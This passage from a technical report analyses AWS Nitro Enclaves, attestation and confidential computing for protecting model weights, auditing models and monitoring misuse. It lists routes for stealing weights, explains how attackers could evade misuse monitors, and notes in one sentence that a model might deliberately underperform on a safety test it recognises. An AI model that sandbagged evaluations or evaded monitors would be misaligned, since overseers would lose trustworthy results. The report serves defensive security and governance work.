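The serving program handles all the data unencrypted. If it writes questions to a log on the parent, the encryption no longer protects them. Published code and reproducible builds therefore matter most for an ordinary chatbot service, where one company owns the model, writes the serving program and administers the parent.

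### Memory and speed

The next figures are illustrations, not measurements. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the simplest case the processor has to read every parameter from memory for each token, so the speed of the memory sets a limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (number of parameters × bytes per parameter)

At 16 bits, a parameter takes 2 bytes. Suppose that the enclave can read 100 GB of memory per second.

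| Parameters | Bits each | Size of the weights | Limit for one user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 16 | 8 GB | about 12 tokens a second |
| 8 billion | 16 | 16 GB | about 6 tokens a second |
| 8 billion | 4 | 4 GB | 25 tokens a second |
| 1 trillion | 16 | 2 TB | one token every 20 seconds |

Six tokens a second is roughly reading speed, which is tolerable for a chatbot but slow for a program that has to process thousands of documents. Storing each parameter in fewer bits makes the model faster but usually reduces quality somewhat. Serving several users at once increases total output, because a single pass over the weights can produce a token for each of them, but no user gets a faster answer. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which raises the maximum speed, but all the weights still have to fit in memory.

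An enclave needs more memory than the model's weights take up, and it has no disk to use if memory runs out. Miles and colleagues tell users to allocate at least four times the size of the image file. They gave their enclave 70,000 MiB, about 73 GB, for a model whose weights take up about 1.1 GB at 16 bits. They don't explain the factor of four, but presumably the image, its unpacked files and the running program's copy of the model are all in memory at the same time. By that rule, an image containing a 16 GB model would need at least 64 GB. Sending the weights in separately and decrypting them piece by piece should need much less.

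Nitro Enclaves' memory and communication limits make it hard to run a trillion-parameter model. An enclave's memory has to come from a single NUMA node, and AWS doesn't support enclaves on its high-memory U instances. Enclaves also can't communicate directly with each other, so splitting the model between enclaves on one parent instance would require sending every intermediate result through the parent.

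Companies normally run large models on accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, whose memory is many times faster. At 4 TB a second, the limit for the 16 GB model would rise from 6 to 250 tokens a second. But an enclave can't use these chips. Amazon's FAQ doesn't state this outright, and describes enclaves only as isolated processors and memory without mentioning GPUs, but the evidence is fairly clear. Ordinary instances reach GPUs and other accelerators through a direct hardware connection, as AWS explains in a post on its security blog. Starting an enclave transfers only processor cores and memory. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a talk by two AWS speakers, also presents a later product as the one that brings "enclave-like features" to servers with accelerators.

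An enclave could pass its calculations to a GPU attached to the parent, but the parent controls that GPU and could read whatever the enclave sent. This limits enclaves to running small models and doing supporting work for large ones. *Running AI-ML Object Detection Model to Process Confidential Data using Nitro Enclaves*, by Awad, Taylor and Desaulniers, describes running a small model that finds objects in confidential images. To support a large model running elsewhere, an enclave could remove patients' names from a record before the model reads it, or check and sign the answer afterwards. The server running the large model would still have access to the rest of the record. An enclave could also hold the keys to a large model's weights and release them only to a GPU server that proves what it is running.

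### What anyone has measured

No published test seems to isolate the performance overhead of running a language model in a Nitro Enclave. Xu, Namazi and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Privacy-Preserving AI-Enabled Decentralized Learning and Employment Records System*. Their software reads transcripts and syllabuses to identify the skills a student has learned. It turns each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), does the same for each skill in a US government catalogue, and scores each skill by its closest match to any sentence in the document. Language processing on about this scale suits an enclave. But they compared the enclave with a different local machine, so any gap in speed reflects both the enclave and the difference in hardware.

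Xu and colleagues also report that the top-ranked skills varied by less than 5% across repeated runs. Their threat model assumes that the attacker controls the hypervisor. Nitro Enclaves can't support this threat model because they have to trust the hypervisor.

A proper test would run the same model in an enclave and in an ordinary virtual machine, on the same type of instance, with the same number of cores and memory from one NUMA node. The model would probably generate text at nearly the same speed in both, because an enclave is itself a virtual machine with its own cores. Loading gigabytes of weights over vsock and decrypting them might make startup noticeably slower in the enclave. AWS says the whole healthcare setup takes about ten minutes, but that includes downloading and encrypting the model and building the image, so it is a poor measure of the enclave's performance.

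### Attesting a whole accelerator server

For models that need accelerators, Amazon offers attestation of the server itself. EC2 instance attestation, released on 23 September 2025, covers instances with GPUs and AI chips (AWS, 2025). Customers could already configure a server so that their own administrators had no access to it, but before this release they could not verify that a particular running server had that configuration.

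A developer first builds an "attestable" Amazon Machine Image (AMI), the template from which a server boots. The build produces reference measurements for the AMI's entire contents. When a server boots from it, NitroTPM, a virtual version of the security chip in many PCs, hashes each program that the firmware runs. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, these programs contain hashes of what may load after them and block anything that doesn't match. A single hash can therefore represent all the code the server will run. NitroTPM stores this hash in PCR4, which enclaves use instead for the ID of the parent instance.

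A key policy can check PCR4 to allow only one exact image, or PCR7, which covers the rules on whose signed boot programs the server accepts. PCR7 stays the same across updates, but a policy that checks it, like one that checks PCR8 in enclaves, can allow old versions with known flaws.

KMS can check these documents without extra software and then release a data key to the server. AWS tells developers in its guide to preparing KMS that anyone else who wants proof has to build their own system to receive and validate the documents. This could be laborious for a trillion-parameter model spread over several servers, because each server would have to attest before it received its share of the weights, and the servers would also need a way to check one another before exchanging intermediate results.

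This arrangement has no separate parent instance, so there is no parent administrator to guard against. The server has its own disk and network connection, and its operating system, accelerator drivers and serving software all have access to the weights or could gain it. The image's builder must leave out remote login and every other way to get into the server, and the key's owner must check this before approving the image.

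The measurements also describe only the server's state at boot. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that a lasting change to the software alters the measurements after the next restart. An attacker who breaks in through a bug could therefore read the weights from memory while the server kept producing valid attestation documents. Enclaves have a similar weakness, but they usually contain much less software and have no direct connection to the internet.

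NitroTPM offers one convenience that enclaves lack, which is key sealing. According to AWS's *NitroTPM for Amazon EC2 instances*, a server can recover a sealed key only after booting into the expected state. The server could therefore keep encrypted weights on its own disk between restarts.

There is less evidence about the accelerator. AWS says on its confidential computing page that attestation proves that an instance runs only trusted software, drivers and boot processes, a list that doesn't include the chip or its firmware. AWS also says that its operators have no way to reach data that customers send to an accelerator, and Wilson says that Amazon's design enforces confidentiality across AI accelerators. A customer can therefore check the driver that controls the GPU, but has to rely on Amazon's statements about what happens on the GPU.

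### Nitro Sandboxes

AWS launched Nitro Sandboxes on 9 November 2026, according to Cross (2026) in *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation*. Containers are packaged applications that normally share an operating system kernel with others on the same machine. A Nitro Sandbox gives a container a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) explains in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security* that the sandbox takes its processors and memory from a parent instance but runs beside it, and the Nitro Hypervisor separates the two. This is similar to an enclave, but Amazon aims sandboxes at a wider range of work, including AI agents that write and run their own code.

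The standard mode, called isolated, protects the server from the code in the sandbox. If an agent runs something malicious, the damage should stay inside the sandbox. Confidential mode also protects the sandbox from the people who run the server, and a customer can configure KMS to require attestation before it releases a key, as with an enclave.

Cross writes that a cluster's administrators then can't read the sandbox's memory. Cross adds that standard management commands still work, including one that lets an administrator run programs inside a live container, but doesn't say whether this applies in confidential mode. If it does, an administrator could use that command to read the secrets, so anyone planning to put weights in a sandbox should check this first. Cross also warns that code in a sandbox can make outbound network calls unless the customer blocks them, which gives a compromised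 program an easier way to send weights out than it would have in an enclave.

Large models face the same obstacle in a sandbox, which has no direct access to a GPU. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) lists this first among the trade-offs in Amazon's documentation. Customers also get half the computing power on instances whose cores run two threads each, and can run at most five sandboxes per vCPU. AWS claims near-native speed for computing and memory. Vaughan-Nichols says readers can trust the sandboxes because Nitro has been in use since 2017. That record is some reassurance about the hypervisor, but the sandbox feature was eight days old when the article appeared.

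### Bedrock and AI Factories

Many companies use large models through Amazon Bedrock, a service in which AWS runs models from several developers. On 2 December 2026, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026) announced that customers could also use Bedrock to run Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in their own data centres. The customer supplies the building and power, and AWS installs and operates the machines, which it calls an AI Factory.

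Amazon says that Nitro v7, its newest platform, provides "Zero Operator Access" for Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs in these factories, and that Bedrock supports the same during inference. It adds that model developers have no access to customers' content. These claims cover the accelerators that large models need, so they go further than Amazon's claims about enclaves. But Amazon doesn't back them with a measurement or signed document that a customer could check. AWS may well use attestation internally before it loads Claude's weights, but a customer who sends a question gets no proof of which code will read it.

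The outside evidence doesn't fill this gap. NCC Group's review predates Nitro v7, and it examined no statements about Bedrock. At the launch of Nitro v7 the day before, as Haranas reported, AWS's chief executive Matt Garman spoke about security only in general terms and mostly gave speed figures, such as 1.6 terabits per second of network bandwidth, four times the previous version's.

Moving the machines into the customer's building keeps questions and answers on the premises, which some laws require. Amazon still operates the machines, and the customer's staff can physically reach the hardware that runs Anthropic's weights. Amazon says it meets the security requirements Anthropic set for this arrangement. Anthropic can presumably demand evidence privately, but the bank or ministry that hosts the machines has only the announcement and its contract to rely on.

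## What enclaves add to weight security and AI governance

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and restrictions. Google DeepMind's plan for preventing this (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*) starts with ordinary measures, such as giving fewer people access to the weights and hardening the software that handles them. Encryption in use, which includes enclaves, comes last and is meant to protect against attackers who have already broken into the servers.

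### Routes to stealing weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) assumes the attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the parent instance, the network and the storage holding the encrypted weights. It also assumes that the model's owner, its users and the cloud provider treat each other as possible attackers. The table applies these assumptions to an AI model small enough to run in a Nitro Enclave. Root access means full administrative control of a machine.

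| Route | Effect of an attested enclave | What the attacker can still try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intruder with root on the parent | closes the direct route | bugs in the enclave's code; the shared cache |
| Insider at the AI lab | narrows it | editing the key policy; copying weights before encryption |
| Insider at the cloud provider | changes little | misusing control of the hypervisor or of KMS |
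| Person with physical access | leaves it open | probing the memory; tampering with the hardware |
| Flaw in the inference code | leaves it open | making the approved program send out the weights |
| Compromised build | narrows it if others can reproduce the build | getting malicious code approved |
| Copying through outputs | leaves it open | training an imitation on the model's answers |

The enclave helps most against an intruder on the parent instance, who could read the weights from memory on an ordinary server. It helps less against someone who can edit the key policy, including, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, an attacker who takes over a lab's AWS administrator account.

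A lab could run its own key service instead. If the service runs on the lab's own machine, nobody can reach it through the AWS account, but the lab has the difficult job of building it securely and making it check attestation documents correctly. The lab could also run the service inside an enclave, so that the key never leaves protected memory. But a Nitro Enclave has no disk, so it would have to run continuously or lose the key. A simpler precaution is to keep the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

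A compromised build is dangerous because the lab may approve the malicious program's hash without knowing what the program contains. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds as one defence.

An enclave can't prevent someone from copying a model through its outputs, because it has to return those outputs to users. Shah and colleagues note that an attacker can query a model over time to recover approximate weights or details of the architecture, or train another model to imitate it. They suggest detecting such attempts and limiting how much each user can query the model.

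### What security standards ask for

Much of the current debate goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. The report defines five security levels (SLs) according to which attackers a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Measures that bear on enclaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | amateurs | basic encryption of weights |
| SL2 | professionals making opportunistic attempts | encryption keys in a key management system |
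| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | access to weights only through restricted software; monitoring of queries |
| SL4 | leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | confidential computing; hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | the most capable states in their top-priority operations | a fully isolated network; keys that nobody can recover |

At SL4, the protected environment must resist physical attack, generate the weights' encryption key itself and keep the only copy. It must also run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing but the model's answers. A Nitro Enclave with a strict key policy can meet the code requirement, but the usual design fails the key requirement because the master key stays in KMS. RAND also considers a cloud service insufficient for SL4 unless the lab's hardware has at least a room to itself, which rules out ordinary rented servers. Nitro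 Enclaves therefore fit best at SL3, where they can serve as the restricted software through which staff use the weights.

A lab would also need protections such as the output limit RAND proposes. At SL4, hardware would cap the data leaving the protected setup each year at, for example, 5% of the weights' size. For a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, that is 100 GB a year, or about 3 kilobytes a second. An attacker who had taken over the inference program would need 20 years to extract all 2 TB. Without a cap, the same theft would take about half an hour at 1 GB a second. But 3 kilobytes a second is only enough text for perhaps a few dozen simultaneous users per protected setup, which helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed about the cost of such limits.

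*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts and officials, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among ways to improve AI security, though it was not on their list of the ten most cost-effective measures. The paper lists Nitro Enclaves as an available technology. It also reports that OpenAI has called for trusted computing on accelerators, and that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies confidential computing for the highest-risk models. Obstacles include managing keys at scale and responding to a security incident when nobody can inspect the enclave.

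*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for SL5 that labs could meet by 2028 or 2029. It calls for accelerators that can block the host server from their memory without relying on the host's software, encrypt the links between chips, and resist tampering. Current products fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs rely on the main processor for part of their isolation, and manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. The draft's "Weight Enclaves" are isolated parts of a lab's network and are unrelated to Nitro Enclaves.

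The agreement among these documents is weaker evidence than it looks because their authors overlap. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, co-wrote the paper with Anthropic and also supplied authors for RAND's 2024 report and Gekker and colleagues' paper.

Labs have to protect the techniques and know-how behind better models as well as their weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with this knowledge, some of which an insider can pass on in a short conversation that an enclave does nothing to prevent.

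### Whether to trust Amazon

Amazon owns the servers, writes the hypervisor and controls the key that signs attestation documents. If Amazon were dishonest or an attacker took over its signing system, a document could list the expected measurements for altered code, and anyone checking it would see nothing wrong. KMS has a similar weakness. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a provider running the key service has physical and network access to that service and could bypass the key policy.

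Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP divide this trust between the chip maker and the cloud provider. With TDX, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the cloud provider's hypervisor never has, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The attestation also depends on the chip maker's keys, so a dishonest cloud provider can't forge it just by changing its own software.

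Amazon's answer relies on its service terms, the NCC Group review and the formal proof of the Nitro Isolation Engine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the terms and the review, and say that a third party has verified Amazon's restrictions on its staff. This overstates the review, since NCC Group worked mainly from interviews and documents. Neither the review nor the proof would stop Amazon as a company from signing a false document. If Amazon broke its contract, the customer would have a legal claim but couldn't use it to undo the theft of the weights.

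The Intel and AMD designs also have a serious weakness. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed the TEE.fail attack. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reported that someone with physical access can place a device between the processor and its memory, record the traffic and use it to extract secret keys from TDX and SEV-SNP. The researchers also extracted attestation keys and used them to run GPU work outside the protected environment while still passing Nvidia's attestation.

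AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms the attack and says that the company plans no fix, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that such technology should guard against physical access. AMD did publish the exclusion in its technical documentation, but many customers want confidential computing to protect them from the cloud provider, which has physical access to every server.

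The division of trust is therefore weaker than it first appears, though it still has value. To use TEE.fail, an attacker must physically tamper with a machine and control its operating system kernel, whereas misuse of Amazon's signing key could affect many servers without physical access to them. But anyone can buy an Intel or AMD server, extract its attestation key in private and try to pass off forged proofs as coming from a genuine data centre. Amazon doesn't sell Nitro servers or support enclaves on Outposts, the servers it installs on customers' premises. None of the reports on TEE.fail describes a test on Nitro hardware, so it isn't clear how well Amazon's own memory encryption would resist the attack.

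Relying on Amazon seems reasonable for a lab worried mainly about hackers and its own staff, but it is a bigger problem when the lab wants to prove something to an outsider who distrusts Amazon.

### Attestable Audits

A regulator may want proof that a developer ran a particular safety test on a particular model. The developer wants to keep the weights secret. The regulator may want to keep the questions secret too, because a developer who has them can train the model to pass. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to do this and built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves. It works as follows:

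1. An enclave starts from a published image. The developer and the auditor each check its attestation document, then send it the encrypted weights and the encrypted test.
2. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox and outputs only an overall score. It publishes an attestation document in a public log, which ties the score to hashes of the weights, the test code and the questions.
3. When a user later queries the model, an enclave checks that the weights match the hash in the log. It returns the answer with a document showing that it came from the audited model.

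The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with its 8 billion parameters compressed to 4 bits each. Schnabl and colleagues used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic requests. They compared the enclave with ordinary Amazon servers and with an Nvidia L40S GPU running the 16-bit version of the model.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | General-knowledge accuracy |
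| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enclave, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary server, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary server, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave was only about 10% slower than an ordinary server with the same number of cores, which fits the expectation that an enclave runs at nearly normal speed. This comparison measures an enclave's overhead more directly than the one by Xu and colleagues. The enclave cost more than twice as much per token, mainly because the customer has to rent a larger parent instance.

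At the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference. The paper gives the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of the GPU, but that figure is for the ordinary four-core server. A test that generated a million tokens in the enclave would cost only $58 but take more than six days.

Compression creates a problem for safety testing. The compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on general knowledge than the 16-bit version, partly because the two runs used different context sizes. A compressed copy might pass a test for a dangerous ability that the full model would fail. Schnabl and colleagues' design includes an optional step in which an enclave compresses the model and attests that the small version came from the large one, but this doesn't prove that the two behave alike.

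Schnabl and colleagues also say that full memory encryption protects the prototype against physical attackers. AWS says its Intel servers encrypt memory starting with the Ice Lake generation. The prototype ran on M5 servers, which have older Intel processors, so it probably lacked this protection.

GPUs could remove the need for compression. Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU version to have an overhead as low as five times, but noted in 2025 that confidential computing did not support several GPUs at once. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a system that supports several, with encrypted links between them. An audit of a large model now looks feasible, but only on hardware other than Nitro Enclaves.

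Even a perfect proof would show only that the test ran and what score it produced. A model that recognises the test might deliberately do badly on it, and the attestation document would accurately record the low score.

### Proof between rival states

A domestic regulator might accept Amazon's signature because it can investigate Amazon and punish it for lying, but a rival state can't do either. Suppose the United States and China agreed to test their most powerful models, and an American lab ran its test in a Nitro Enclave. To accept the result, China would have to believe that Amazon would refuse to sign a false document if the American government asked it to. Moving the test to Intel, AMD or Nvidia hardware would not help much, because those companies are American too.

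Physical attacks make the problem worse because the state under inspection controls the building and the machines, and it has far more time and money than a university research group.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit independently on several kinds of hardware, so that each party can choose which proof to trust. This could work between states if each supplied one of the platforms. But every platform would hold the weights and the questions, and a flaw in any one of them could leak both. The American lab would also have to load its weights onto Chinese hardware, which it would almost certainly refuse to do.

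Hardware that both sides have examined would be more promising. Two states can compile the same source code and compare the results, but they can't check a finished chip that way. They could pick chips at random from a shared batch, take some apart, and put the rest in sealed machines under joint guard. The tamper protection that Thiergart and colleagues want for accelerators would make the seals more credible. Nitro Enclaves don't suit this arrangement, because they run on a closed-source hypervisor in facilities that Amazon controls.

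Attestation also covers only the machines that take part. It can't show that a state has no secret data centre or undeclared model, so a treaty would still need inspections or some way to track chips.

### Private prompts and misuse monitoring

An enclave can hide users' prompts from the company that runs the model, but the company may need those prompts to catch misuse. RAND calls for automated and manual monitoring of queries at SL3 and above. Shah and colleagues list information that can help detect misuse, including the current conversation, the user's earlier conversations, other users' conversations and the user's background.

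The conflict arises only when a lab that protects its weights also promises users that nobody else can read their prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat secrecy of the weights and secrecy of the prompts as independent, so if a lab only wants to protect its weights, its service can read each prompt before passing it to the enclave.

One option is to run the monitor inside the enclave. A small classifier could check each prompt and answer and block harmful ones without showing them to anyone. Shah and colleagues also describe probes, which check the model's internal activity for signs of misuse and need little computing power. Users could check the attestation document to confirm that the monitor sends out nothing except, say, a yes-or-no flag.

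A misuse monitor running in an enclave would work best when the misuse is visible within one conversation. Shah and colleagues warn that an attacker can split a harmful request into many harmless-looking ones. To detect this, the monitor would need a record of earlier conversations, perhaps from several accounts. The enclave would have to encrypt that record, store it outside, and guard against someone deleting it or replacing it with an old copy.

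Users need to inspect the monitor's code to know what it reports, but attackers could study a published classifier to find prompts that get past it. The lab could publish the program that limits what the monitor can send out and load the classifier's weights separately as a secret. Users would then know how much information could leave the enclave, but not which prompts would trigger a flag.

Human review is harder to fit in. Automated monitors make mistakes, so someone at the lab may need to read a flagged conversation before banning a user or reporting a crime. The enclave could release flagged conversations under a published rule, but a false alarm could then expose a private conversation.
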